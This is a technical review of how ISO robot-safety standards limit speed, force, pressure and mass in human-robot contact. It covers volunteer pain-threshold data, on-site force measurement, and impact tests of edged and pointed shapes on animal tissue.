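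The standard required a robot to meet only one of the three caps, whereas a box requires all of them to hold. A robot that kept to 0.25 m/s could have any mass and push with any force, so the KR500 in the table above would have met the rule. A press moving at one centimetre per second could have met the power condition while pushing with 8,000 N. The three caps did not exclude such cases, though the standard also required a risk assessment, which should have caught them.

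ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) explains that a speed of 250 mm/s or less gives people time to move away or stop the robot. The speed figure was not meant to limit the force of a contact, and the reasoning behind it fails for someone whose hand is already trapped. The document also does not cover sharp edges, so it sets no minimum contact area.

Haddadin and colleagues criticised the rule mainly for being too strict, calling it "unnecessarily restrictive and overly undifferentiated". They drove a 14 kg lightweight arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s, eight times the speed cap. Every injury index for the head, neck and chest stayed in the lowest quarter of the range that car-safety testers class as very low injury.

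These indices come from car crashes, though, and are designed to detect severe injuries. The same researchers estimated in an earlier paper that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, even if the head was free to move. The case for a higher speed limit is therefore strong for a light arm that hits a free head, but much weaker for a heavy arm.

Their word "undifferentiated" describes the problem better than "restrictive" does. The rule set the same limits for a face and a thigh, for a 14 kg arm and a two-tonne one, and for free and clamped contact, so it could forbid harmless motions and permit dangerous ones.

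ISO dropped the figures of 80 W and 150 N in the 2011 edition and left the limits to the risk assessment of each installation, which was more flexible but gave engineers less guidance. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, complain that the older editions often referred to the risk assessment without specifying which measures to adopt. ISO added the limits for each body region in 2016.

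### The 2025 box for small robots

Fixed caps returned in 2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of Part 1, divides robots into two classes. A robot belongs to Class I only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg
- the tip of its arm cannot move faster than 250 mm/s
- it cannot exert more than 50 N

This time the robot has to meet every condition even at its maximum capability, without relying on safety functions. An AI model cannot make the robot exceed such caps, because the hardware isn't capable of it.

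The test method applies the force over at least 0.5 cm², so 50 N produces no more than 100 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues at Italy's national institute for insurance against accidents at work point out that both values are below the standard's limits for every part of the body. They also found that one part of the text refers to 0.5 cm² and another to 1 cm², and asked for clarification.

The worst combination is more likely to cause pain than this suggests. The lowest force limit in the standard's table of body regions is 65 N, for the face, but the median volunteer in Mainz felt pain at the jaw muscle at 15 N. At 19 of the 28 places the Magdeburg team tested, 100 N/cm² is above the pressure limit they measured. These comparisons concern pain, though, and are weak evidence about injury.

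The 50 N cap may not cover impacts either. Ferraro and colleagues note that the standard does not clearly define the clamping force to be measured, and they interpret it as the force in the worst quasi-static contact. On that reading, the other two caps determine how much force an impact can have. Under the standard's simplified calculation, a 10 kg arm without a load has an effective mass of 5 kg. At 0.25 m/s, it would strike a clamped hand with 153 N, which is acceptable for a brief impact. BGIA gives the face the same stiffness as the hand, so a clamped face would also receive 153 N, which exceeds its 65 N limit for a brief impact.

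The largest gap is again the tool. Part 1 treats the robot as a product without a gripper or anything else at the end of its arm, so a Class I robot remains Class I when it holds a screwdriver, even though the screwdriver's tip may touch a person over less than the test's minimum area.

ISO uses the class to decide how reliable the safety functions must be, and does not present it as proof that contact is harmless. A Class I robot needs only performance level b, two steps below the usual level d. The engineer who installs the robot still has to assess the whole application. Ferraro and colleagues suggest defining some low-risk uses as safe by design, probably with additional criteria. By the box argument, those criteria would have to include a minimum contact area for the tool.

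### How much of this applies to the standard

Most of these failures arise when caps are applied separately, and do not apply to ISO/TS 15066 when it is used as intended. The standard combines force with area, and speed with mass. When engineers measure a contact at the highest speed and force that the safety functions allow, the measuring device records the combined effect of the impact and the motors' push. This tests the two limits together at their maximum, at least for the surfaces and postures the engineers chose.

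The standard's formula for clamped contact wrongly treats the body part as free to move. For a hand and a 5.5 kg robot, this gives a speed limit of 0.70 m/s instead of 0.22 m/s, and at 0.70 m/s the robot would exert about 450 N on a clamped hand. Zanella and colleagues found the largest discrepancies for the neck, arms and hands, which have soft tissue and little mass. An engineer who relies on the formula would not discover the error without also measuring the contact on a fixed device.

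### What a safe corner costs

An engineer who wants to keep fixed caps can set them low enough to make the corner safe. Zanella and colleagues calculated what this would cost for the Panda arm, with no tool or load. They assumed that the robot might hit a face, that the head might be clamped, and that the robot's effective mass was always 5.545 kg. With a force limit of 65 N and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the permitted speed is

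v = 65 / √(5.545 × 75,000) ≈ 0.10 m/s

At this speed, the arm takes ten seconds to travel one metre.

The reference speed in the table applies to a robot that has three pieces of information: which body part it might hit, confirmation that the person can move away, and its own effective mass, calculated for each posture. The other columns show how much of this speed remains as the robot loses that information. The clamping columns also use the lower force limits for sustained contact.

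| Body part | Reference speed (m/s) | Fixed mass | Possible clamping | Both | Both, and possibly the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Neck | 1.62 | 84% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.55 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 56% | 49% | 27% | 12% |

For the hand, most of the lost speed comes from allowing for clamping. A robot that could reliably rule out trapping a hand would regain much of that speed, even with a fixed mass. For the chest, most of the lost speed comes from not knowing which body part is in the way, because the limit for the face is much lower.

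The reference speed for the hand seems high. The table implies 2.0 m/s, but the standard's impact limit of 280 N gives 1.4 m/s with the fixed mass. Using 280 N throughout would leave about 7% of the reference speed instead of 5%, which is still a loss of more than 90%.

Even at this low speed, the robot is safe only if the part that touches a person is broad. The arm in the opening example reached the technician's hand at exactly 0.10 m/s and pushed with 40 N, well below the 65 N limit for a face. The calculation assumes the worst body part, the worst kind of contact and a fixed mass, but it doesn't account for the most dangerous tool the robot could hold.

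Suppose the caps also had to cover a point with an area of one square millimetre. The pressure limit for the back of the hand would allow a force of 1.9 N, about the weight of 190 ml of water. The contact formula would limit a 5.5 kg robot to 3 mm/s near a clamped hand. These figures are rough, but no factory could use a robot with such limits. An engineer can avoid such low limits by allowing only tools with a known minimum contact area, which gives the AI model fewer tools to choose from. The engineer can instead lower the force and speed limits whenever the robot picks up something sharper, but that is a combined limit rather than separate caps.

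## Whether the thresholds and the contact formula match real contacts

A limit that combines force, mass and speed correctly still fails if its numbers are wrong. Researchers have tested the contact formula and threshold table in ISO/TS 15066 and found each too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

### The formula against four robot arms

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) compared the formula's predictions with measured forces in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification. They drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that stood in for a clamped hand. They used the specification's limit of 280 N for a brief impact on a hand. Such devices imitate the hand with a spring, as the formula does, so a large gap between predicted and measured force probably comes from the robot.

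The speed the formula allows depends on the mass the engineer enters for the hand. The four arms may travel at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s with the standard's 0.6 kg, which suits a hand that can move away, but at only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s with an unlimited mass, which represents a hand that cannot move. Kirschner and colleagues did not run tests at the faster speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the most their device could take. For an immovable hand at those speeds, the formula predicts between 830 and 1,150 N.

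They ran the slower tests at two points in each arm's workspace, one central and the other 10 to 20 cm further from the base. The speeds were slightly below the calculated maximum, so the table also gives the force the formula predicts at the actual speeds.

| Arm | Speed (m/s) | Predicted force (N) | Measured, central point (N) | Measured, outer point (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 258 | 289 | 228 |
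| UR10e | 0.28 | 253 | 316 | 230 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 256 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 | 258 | 427 | 292 |

All four arms exceeded 280 N at the central point, even though the speeds were meant for a clamped hand. Only the Techman exceeded it at the outer point. The UR10e's central reading is uncertain, because the paper's text describes it as more than 100 N above the limit but its table gives 316 N.

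The Techman result is the most surprising because the measured force was 65% above the prediction, even though the team's method should have made the prediction too high. The team had no figures for the mass of the arm's moving parts, so it used the weight of the whole arm.

A better estimate of the mass did not help. A full dynamic model of the Franka arm put its effective mass at 2.9 kg, instead of the standard's 5.5 kg. The lower mass allowed a speed of 0.55 m/s, at which the device measured 413 N at the central point and 347 N at the outer one. The standard's overestimate of this arm's mass had partly concealed another error.

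That other error is probably that the formula leaves out the push of the motors, which continues until the controller detects the contact and reverses. Including a steady push of about 130 N in the calculation would account for both the Franka's 413 N and the Techman's 427 N. This figure is inferred, since nobody measured the push separately. Kirschner and colleagues also think a usable model would need to include the robot's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance, both of which vary with posture.

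They conclude that engineers should not use the formula to estimate impact forces on a hand, and propose using maps of measured forces instead. Each map shows how hard a particular arm hits at each speed and position. An engineer could take a starting speed from the map and confirm it with a few measurements.

### Two meanings of "transient"

An engineer could choose the faster speed in good faith, because ISO/TS 15066 first classifies contact by whether the body part can recoil and later adds the contact's duration as a second criterion. A short blow to a trapped hand fits neither of the later definitions. Such blows are realistic, since most collaborative arms back away once they detect a collision.

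Kirschner and colleagues quote a white paper from TÜV Austria, a testing company, that describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, after which the person can withdraw. An engineer who reads the standard this way may enter a mass of 0.6 kg for a hand that is trapped when the robot hits it. For the UR10e, this raises the permitted speed from 0.28 to 1.25 m/s and the kinetic energy about twentyfold. An engineer who instead treats every contact with a trapped hand as quasi-static has to apply the 140 N limit, which all eight measurements in the table exceed.

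Half a second is also far too long to help judge the peak of an impact. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck volunteers with a pendulum and found that the force peaked after 29 to 41 milliseconds on average. A robot that backs away after 200 milliseconds keeps the contact "short", but it does so long after the force has peaked.

Kirschner and colleagues recommend classifying contacts as constrained or unconstrained, depending on whether the body part can move, and separately classifying forces as dynamic or quasi-static, depending on the phase of the contact. They examined a 2020 draft of the revised ISO 10218-2, which moved the early definitions into footnotes and included more about measurement. They considered the draft an improvement but found that it still did not adequately define the difference between the types of contact.

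Slow clamping raises a similar problem, because the standard's speed calculation still treats the body part as free to move. If M is the robot's effective mass and m that of the body part, a robot that moves at the calculated speed exceeds the limit on a clamped body part by a factor of

√(1 + M/m)

For a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, the factor is 3.2 for the hand, 1.9 for the forearm and only 1.07 for the back, to which the standard assigns a mass of 40 kg. The factor is largest for light body parts, which fits the warning by Zanella and colleagues that the rule may understate the risk when a robot clamps a hand, an arm or a neck.

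### Who the volunteer data leave out

Even a perfect prediction of force must be compared with a threshold, and the thresholds come from a limited group of people. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Magdeburg results and proposed new limits. Their model estimates the share of a workforce that would feel pain at a given load, so it also shows how much the limits depend on who is in the workforce.

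The Magdeburg physicians had ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nearby nerves, so Behrens and colleagues estimated its limits by raising those for the temple by a fifth, the difference between the two places in the Mainz study. This gives 70 N for slow pressure and 110 N for an impact, compared with 150 N and 300 N in the standard. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, started from the jaw muscle and arrived at 80 N for an impact. Both are estimates of when pain begins, which may not be the right measure if the main danger is to the nerves.

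As in Mainz, women often felt pain at lower forces than men. Behrens and colleagues accepted this difference as real at 14 of 24 places on the body, including the breastbone, abdomen and thigh. At the other ten, the groups may have been too small to show one. No group had more than 16 women, and according to research they cite, a study needs at least 41 women and 41 men for a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

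The proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. For slow, blunt pressure on the breastbone, this gives a limit of 80 N. According to the model, 93% of women and 61% of men would feel pain at that force. At the standard's 140 N, the figures rise to 99% and 91%. Applying the same criterion to an all-female workforce would give a limit of about 50 N.

The limit depends just as much on which percentile is chosen. Behrens and colleagues kept the standard's 75th percentile, which gives 145 N for slow, blunt pressure on the back of the hand, close to the standard's 140 N. Using the median would lower the limit to 107 N, and sparing all but the most sensitive tenth of people would lower it to 58 N. More experiments could make these figures more precise, but someone would still have to choose the percentile, and so decide what share of workers a robot may hurt.

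The volunteers were also healthier than many workforces. The Magdeburg physicians turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications or bias the results. Han's 2024 study excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or musculoskeletal disease, among other conditions. Many people with these conditions work in factories. Diabetes is a particular concern because it can damage nerves and dull pain. If someone has this nerve damage, a high pain threshold is not evidence that their tissue can bear more force.

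These studies did not include children or people past working age, so the data do not support using the limits in settings open to the public. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 excludes those settings from its scope.

### Where the limits are too strict or too lax

Whether a limit is too strict depends on what it is meant to prevent. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* bases the permitted strain on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise, depending on the risk of a collision. Behrens and colleagues report early findings that blunt injuries begin at about three times the load that first causes pain. The factor of three is a rough guide, because they know of only one study of the onset of injury in several people, and it was a pilot.

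The next table compares the standard's limits for impacts with the pain-based limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact. A ratio below 1 means the standard is stricter. A ratio above 3 means the standard may permit bruising.

| Place struck | Standard's limit (N) | Pain-based limit (N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nape (seventh neck vertebra) | 300 | 70 | 4.3 |
| Shoulder joint | 420 | 100 | 4.2 |
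| Breastbone | 280 | 110 | 2.5 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 90 | 2.4 |
| Forearm muscle | 320 | 170 | 1.9 |
| Back of the hand | 280 | 250 | 1.1 |
| Forehead | 130 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Pad of the index finger | 280 | 390 | 0.7 |

If the aim is only to prevent injury, the limits for the forehead and fingers look very strict, and a robot could hit a fingertip considerably harder without leaving a bruise. The limits for the nape and shoulder look too lax by either criterion. A robot that stays within them could bruise someone, though there is no evidence in these data that it would break a bone. The ratio of three has not been established for the nape, and a bruise may not be the most important injury there.

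Behrens and colleagues strapped each body part in place, whereas Han's team left the volunteers free to recoil, which is closer to an ordinary bump. Their pendulum weighed about 13 kg, struck at up to 2 m/s, and carried either a cylinder with a 40 mm radius or a wedge with a 5 mm rounded edge. The table shows the force at or below which three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain.

| Place struck | Standard's limit (N) | Han, cylinder (N) | Han, wedge (N) | Behrens, foam disc (N) |
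|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 | 272 | 168 | 115 |
| Thigh | 440 | 311 | 255 | 204 |

The standard's limits are higher than every measurement in both studies. The wedge reddened the skin on two volunteers' thighs, but nobody bruised. This fits the view that pain comes well before injury, at least for healthy young adults.

The two studies still disagree widely, partly because all 37 of Han's volunteers were men, aged 19 to 32. Too few women had applied. For an all-male group, the model of Behrens and colleagues gives about 143 N for the upper arm and 248 N for the thigh. That nearly closes the gap with the wedge on the thigh but leaves a large one with the cylinder on the upper arm. Han's team attributes much of the remaining difference to contact area, since the foam disc was only 30 mm across. A single force limit for each part of the body cannot account for the effect of contact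 area.

Two other South Korean studies also tested only men. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men at 29 places on the body, and the 2019 study whose pressures resembled those from Magdeburg tested 90 men at 15 places. Together, the three studies add 167 sets of results, all from men. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues regard this newer work as a better basis for safety limits than the standard's table, because it gives measured distributions for particular kinds of contact.

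The Magdeburg results had already pointed towards lower pressure limits. Behrens and colleagues add an example from the abdomen, where the Mainz team reported a 90th-percentile peak pressure of 335 N/cm². If one square centimetre of the probe carried that pressure, the force would be about 335 N, but the Mainz team's force threshold there was only 36 N. Soft tissue spreads a load, so it is hard to explain such a large difference by force concentrating at the probe's edges.

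### Measuring the force on site

A defender of the standard can accept most of these criticisms of the formula and reply that engineers should measure the force at the workplace. This answers Kirschner and colleagues well, because a measurement includes the motors' push and the delay before the arm retreats, and does not require knowing the arm's effective mass.

ISO published a method for these measurements, ISO/PAS 5672, in November 2023. Vincent and Dossogne, in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, trace it to a Danish proposal to expand the test methods in a draft of ISO 10218-2. ISO/PAS 5672 also covers how to analyse the results and the characteristics the measuring device must have. It applies to professional use in industry and services, and therefore to some workplaces for which the standard's contact limits were not written. It does not apply to consumer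 or medical robots, although ISO says the methods can be used for them where appropriate.

The device imitates living tissue with a spring and a soft pad, and a thin film on the pad records how the pressure is distributed. The stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 come from the same literature survey as the force limits. According to Behrens and Zimmermann, nobody had verified these stiffness values on people. They therefore used the Magdeburg impact tests to work out how far each body part compresses as the force rises.

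In the measurements, most tissue was soft at first and then stiffened. The stiffness of the back of the hand rose from 28 N/mm to 48 N/mm after 2.5 mm of compression, whereas the standard uses 75 N/mm throughout. The measured curve implies that the hand has absorbed 0.69 J by the time the force reaches 250 N, compared with 0.42 J for the standard's spring. The standard's speed limit for the hand is therefore too strict. Its limit for the forehead is too lax, because the tissue there stiffens to 233 N/mm and the standard uses 150 N/mm. At 130 N, the forehead has absorbed 0.039 J, about a third less than the standard assumes.

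These curves are approximate. The foam disc deformed along with the tissue, so Behrens and Zimmermann had to scale up results from the smaller metal probe. They assumed, based on a separate study for Panasonic, that pain begins at the same depth of compression whatever the size of the contact surface.

The same blow produces a higher force reading on a measuring device with a stiffer spring. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet from the insurers' research institute formerly called BGIA, corrects for this. It calculates how much energy a body part would absorb between the moment the robot can detect the contact and the moment the force reaches its limit. It then finds the force at which the device would have absorbed the same energy. For the back of the hand, this force is 250 N on a device with a 75 N/mm spring and a standard pad, and about 300 N on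 one with a 150 N/mm spring.

In IFA's worked example, an engineer has found that a robot could hit a worker's hands and arms. The engineer sets a reduced speed and a detection threshold of 50 N. For the hand, the engineer uses a measuring device with a 75 N/mm spring, and the lowest limits are 250 N and 205 N/cm². For the arm, the engineer uses a device with a 25 N/mm spring, and the lowest limits are 150 N and 145 N/cm².

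IFA took its limits from the Magdeburg research instead of the standard, which can change whether a robot passes. A robot that hits a forearm with 250 N is within the standard's limit of 320 N but far above IFA's limit of 150 N. Measuring the force more carefully cannot resolve this disagreement, because the thresholds themselves differ.

IFA recommends at least two measurements, one on a hard device and one on a soft one, because its conversion does not account for how the robot's controller reacts. It also warns that many installations exceed the limits unnecessarily because of incorrectly set safety parameters. Measurement can catch this mistake, which a calculation based on the intended settings would miss.

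### What a measurement can miss

The measuring device is a compromise between measuring force and measuring pressure. A pad soft enough to imitate the first few millimetres of tissue would wrinkle the pressure film, and the folds would produce false peaks. Behrens and Zimmermann therefore chose a firmer pad, which doesn't reproduce that initial softness. As a result, the device can absorb less energy and the test is slightly too strict. They conclude that a spring and a pad "will always be an inaccurate surrogate for humans".

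The error goes the other way for the forehead. Under the small metal probe, the stiffest combination of spring and pad reached only 74 N/mm, less than a third of the stiffness measured in the tissue. A device this soft registers little more than half the force that a blow would exert on a real forehead, so an engineer who compares the reading with the unconverted limit of 130 N may approve a robot that hits too hard. IFA's conversion lowers the limit to compensate, but IFA cautions that conversions between very different stiffnesses do not always make biomechanical sense.

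Pressure during a fast impact is harder to measure than force. Han's team attached a pressure film to its pendulum but discarded the results, because the film did not cover the whole contact surface and probably responded too slowly to capture the peak. A workplace test may have the same difficulties, and the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit when the contact surface is small.

The test setup also has to match the contact. The fixed device that DGUV requires overstates the force on a hand that can move away. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from a project on robot safety, is designed for body parts that are free to move. An engineer who uses it needs to be certain that the worker's hand cannot get trapped there.

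ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover friction, shearing or falls, and it gives no method for identifying contact hazards, so the engineer has to decide which contacts to test. In the experiment by Kirschner and colleagues, the Techman arm hit the device with 292 N at the outer point and 427 N at a point 20 cm closer to its base, at the same speed. An engineer who tested only the outer point might have lowered the speed by a few per cent and approved an arm that still exceeded the limit by more than 100 N elsewhere in its workspace.

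## Whether the limits cover edges, points and held tools

A spring and a soft pad can be used to measure how hard a padded arm or a rounded gripper would hit a hand, but they are much less useful for judging the harm from a knife. Blunt objects injure mainly by squeezing tissue, whereas sharp ones cut or pierce the skin, and the force needed to do so may be well within the limits for a blunt surface.

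### How an edge injures

When a flat surface presses on a hand, the skin sinks in over the whole contact area and the load spreads into the tissue below. An edge folds the skin around a narrow line and stretches it sharply on both sides. The skin splits where the stretch exceeds its strength, even if the tissue a few millimetres away carries almost no load.

Average pressure is a poor measure of contact with a sharp edge, and a pressure film may not detect the high pressure under the edge. In an invented example, a blade presses on a hand with 20 N along an edge 20 mm long and 0.02 mm wide, so the pressure under the edge is 5,000 N/cm². A film with cells of one square millimetre, like the one used in Mainz, would spread that force over 20 cells and register 100 N/cm², which is within the standard's limit for the back of the hand.

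Sliding adds to the damage. A knife resting on a tomato hardly marks it but cuts easily when drawn across the skin. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) divide the force of a sliding contact into a part that pushes into the body and a part that runs along its surface. The second part drags the skin and soft tissue over the stiffer tendon and bone, which strains the layers unevenly. The standard's force limits do not distinguish between the two parts.

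Pain is also a less reliable warning of injury when the contact is sharp. Blunt pressure nearly always hurt the Mainz volunteers before it left a mark, but people often don't feel a paper cut as it happens. If the probe were a blade, a volunteer who stopped the test at the first hint of pain might already be bleeding.

### How the standard treats sharp contact

The standard's pressure limits come from tests with the rounded 14 mm plunger used in Mainz. The standard has no thresholds for anything sharper. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard advises engineers to avoid contact with edges and corners. The 2026 paper notes that the data in the new edition of ISO 10218-2 still do not cover collisions with edged or pointed objects.

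The defence of contact limits in the opening example allowed the screwdriver to press on the hand with 11 N. That figure is extrapolated from tests with a plunger that had about 30 times the area of the blade's tip, and no volunteer test supports the extrapolation. An engineer who follows the standard would instead have to prevent the blade from touching anyone.

That advice is reasonable for a robot that packs cardboard boxes, but harder to follow when the job involves sharp objects, such as driving screws or fitting circuit boards. Kirschner and colleagues doubt that industrial robots working with people can avoid edged contacts completely, and they ran experiments to find out how dangerous such contacts are.

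### Knives on a lightweight arm

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) began studying the question before the standard's contact limits existed. *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) reported that a robot's collision detection performed well on biological tissue even with sharp tools. Two longer accounts followed, *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2010) and *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011).

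The team fitted a 14 kg arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued the tools into rigid mountings so that looseness would not soften the impact. The arm then stabbed and cut a block of silicone and a pig's leg at various speeds, with and without collision detection.

One of the first tests used the kitchen knife at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for robots working with people. The arm's target lay 8 cm inside the silicone. Without collision detection, the blade went in 35 mm, at a contact force of 220 N. The contact limits that ISO published five years later allow 220 N for a brief impact on the abdomen. The depth in silicone is only a rough guide to the depth in an abdomen, but the test shows that a robot can stay within the recommended speed, and within a force acceptable for a blunt surface, and still drive a knife several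 centimetres into soft material.

*Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010), a news report on the 2010 paper, describes some of the wounds in the silicone and pork as deep enough to have killed a living person. With collision detection on, the cuts were shallower, and sometimes the blade did not penetrate. Sami Haddadin, who led the work, demonstrated the system on his bare arm.

Beciri (2010) explains in *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea?* that the arm had torque and position sensors in every joint, and that its controller used a detailed model of the arm's motion to detect when something had touched it. The force sensor at the wrist only recorded the results.

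Collision detection helps more against a stab than against a hard, blunt blow, whose force peaks before any robot can react. A blade entering soft tissue meets resistance more gradually. At 0.25 m/s it takes 40 milliseconds to advance one centimetre, which leaves the robot time to stop or retreat. But a detector that relies on contact force can respond only once the blade is pressing on the skin.

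### Edges dropped onto pig and chicken

The DLR tests used real tools, so their results are hard to apply to other shapes. For the 2024 study, Robin Kirschner and colleagues in Munich tested three simple shapes across a range of masses and speeds.

The shapes were a right-angled wedge, a pointed corner and a sheet 1.5 mm thick, all made of a hard aluminium alloy and left with unrounded edges. Electromagnets lifted a sledge carrying one of these shapes, then dropped it onto a specimen on a table. The falling mass ranged from 0.5 to 8 kg and the speed from 0.2 to 2 m/s. This was clamped contact, because the specimen could not move away.

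Kirschner and colleagues used pig dew claws (the small toes at the back of the foot) and chicken drumsticks as substitutes for the human hand. They struck 117 dew claws and 39 drumsticks at three places each, for 351 and 117 impacts respectively. After each impact they examined the skin, then opened the specimen to look for damage to muscle and bone.

The claws mostly showed imprints and cuts. Above 1 m/s, the pointed corner also injured muscle, even with a mass of 0.6 kg, and the sheet injured bone with a mass of 2.6 kg. Muscle injuries and fractures were more common in the drumsticks.

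The table shows the average peak force for each kind of skin injury, with the spread of the measurements.

| Shape | Pig claw, imprint only (N) | Pig claw, skin cut (N) | Chicken drumstick, skin cut (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 498 ± 389 | 1,279 ± 772 | 93 ± 27 |
| Pointed corner | 197 ± 192 | 496 ± 391 | 78 ± 18 |
| Sheet | 350 ± 351 | 860 ± 448 | 94 ± 0 |

These were brief impacts, so they are better compared with the standard's 280 N limit for a hand than with its 140 N limit for sustained pressure. The average cutting forces were far above both limits for the pig claws and below both for the chicken. The chicken results suggest that the hand limit does not protect against edges, though the pig results alone might suggest that it does.

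Neither animal is a good match for a person. Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, and the heat treatment at slaughter toughens it. Chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick. Chicken bones are hollow, which makes the fractures in the drumsticks hard to interpret. The pig's bones are a better model. They broke at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, and in an earlier study most human fingers clamped in a car window broke at between 1,011 and 2,129 N, although a few broke at forces as low as 291 N.

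Differences in skin may not explain the whole gap. A softer specimen deforms more, which lowers the peak force for the same impact. The drumsticks were also tested in only a third as many impacts as the claws, so the averages may not cover the same mix of masses and speeds.

The pig results alone cast doubt on a force limit for sharp objects. At about 500 N, the wedge typically left an imprint, while the pointed corner typically cut the skin. The force at which the corner cut also varied so widely that some cuts probably occurred below 280 N. Nobody could choose one force that separates harmless contacts from cuts without knowing the object's shape.

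Kirschner and colleagues tested each combination of shape, mass and speed on only three specimens. They therefore did no statistical analysis, and the averages are best read as a rough indication of scale. Dead tissue also does not bruise, so an impact that left only an imprint might have bruised a living finger.

### Trials with a screwdriver and a breadboard

The Munich team proposes limiting mass and speed instead of force, and uses the drop tests to find combinations that leave only an imprint. They tried this on a robot arm with two real parts, a Phillips screwdriver and a breadboard (a thin board for electronic components). Each time, the arm moved towards a wall and hit a pig claw tied in front of it.

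They first searched for a posture that minimized the arm's effective mass. They then chose a speed that seemed safe for that mass, based on the drop tests.

| | Screwdriver | Breadboard |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass | 1.50 kg | 1.92 kg |
| Speed | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Kinetic energy | 0.0075 J | 0.038 J |
| Successful hits on the bone | 16 | 13 |
| Imprints | 8 | 13 |
| Injuries to skin, muscle or bone | 0 | 0 |

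These results are encouraging, because both parts had edges that, under the standard, an engineer should keep away from people, and both hit a trapped specimen without breaking its skin. But with no cuts in 16 hits, the true cut rate could still be as high as about 17%. The specimens were also pig claws, the tougher of the two substitutes, and the arm was in an unusually favourable posture. Its effective mass could be two to four times as high in a less favourable one.

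Kirschner and colleagues conclude that sharp contacts without open injuries seem feasible below 0.5 m/s, and up to 1 m/s if the mass is low enough. Their next paper, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gives a less optimistic account of the same drop tests. It reports that the masses that left only imprints at low speeds were mostly below 4 kg, and that speeds of at least 0.25 m/s easily caused cuts.

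If the later description is right, the usual speed cap of 250 mm/s leaves little or no margin when a robot holding something sharp can trap a finger. A 4 kg mass moving at that speed has 0.125 J of kinetic energy, an eighth of the energy cap in the opening example.

### When the hand can move away

Most accidental contacts happen in open space, where the hand can recoil. The Munich team studied these by hanging the specimen from one pendulum and swinging another into it. The specimen's pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, to represent a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kg, to represent a whole arm. The other pendulum represented robots with effective masses of about 3 to 9 kg. The team carried out 720 impacts on pig claws and the backs of pig feet, using the same three shapes.

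The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin when the robot's speed stayed below a given cap.

| Shape | Mass struck | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.6 kg | 0% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Wedge | 6.4 kg | 0% | 8.3% | 31.8% |
| Pointed corner | 2.6 kg | 0% | 25.0% | 54.2% |
| Pointed corner | 6.4 kg | 16.7% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Sheet | 2.6 kg | 0% | 6.3% | 40.6% |
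| Sheet | 6.4 kg | 0% | 6.3% | 39.6% |

Lower speed reduces injury. None of the impacts at up to 1 m/s injured tendon or bone, and at up to 0.5 m/s only the pointed corner cut the skin. But the same speed cap protects much less against some shapes than others. At up to 1 m/s, the corner cut the lighter specimens in a quarter of impacts, while the wedge never did.

The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as in the clamped tests. The back of the pig's foot withstood the wedge and the sheet better than the claws did. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that a robot able to tell a hand from a finger before contact could in theory move up to eight times faster, if imprints are acceptable.

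The lowest speeds are the least certain. When the team aimed for 0.25 m/s, the usual speed cap, the pendulum struck at 0.34 m/s on average, with a spread of 0.10 m/s. The experiment therefore tested that cap only approximately.

### Glancing blows and energy limits

In the 2024 pendulum tests, the shape always hit the specimen straight on. Blades cut by sliding, so a glancing blow might do more damage. The 2026 study tested this with 1,080 impacts at 45° and 70° to the specimen, at 1 to 2 m/s.

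It found the opposite. About 11% of the impacts at 45° caused a cut, graze or tendon injury, compared with 19% at 70°, and straight impacts were worse than either. The 45° impacts produced fewer cuts (27 compared with 80) but more grazes (31 compared with 19). This is probably because the shape slid off and much of its energy stayed in the moving pendulums.

For accidental bumps, this result means that an engineer who tests a straight impact has probably covered the glancing ones. It applies only to a hand that is free to move. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the forces along the skin grow when the body part cannot recoil, a case they did not test. They also used right-angled pieces of metal, not sharpened blades, so the result does not show that a robot can safely draw a knife across a hand.

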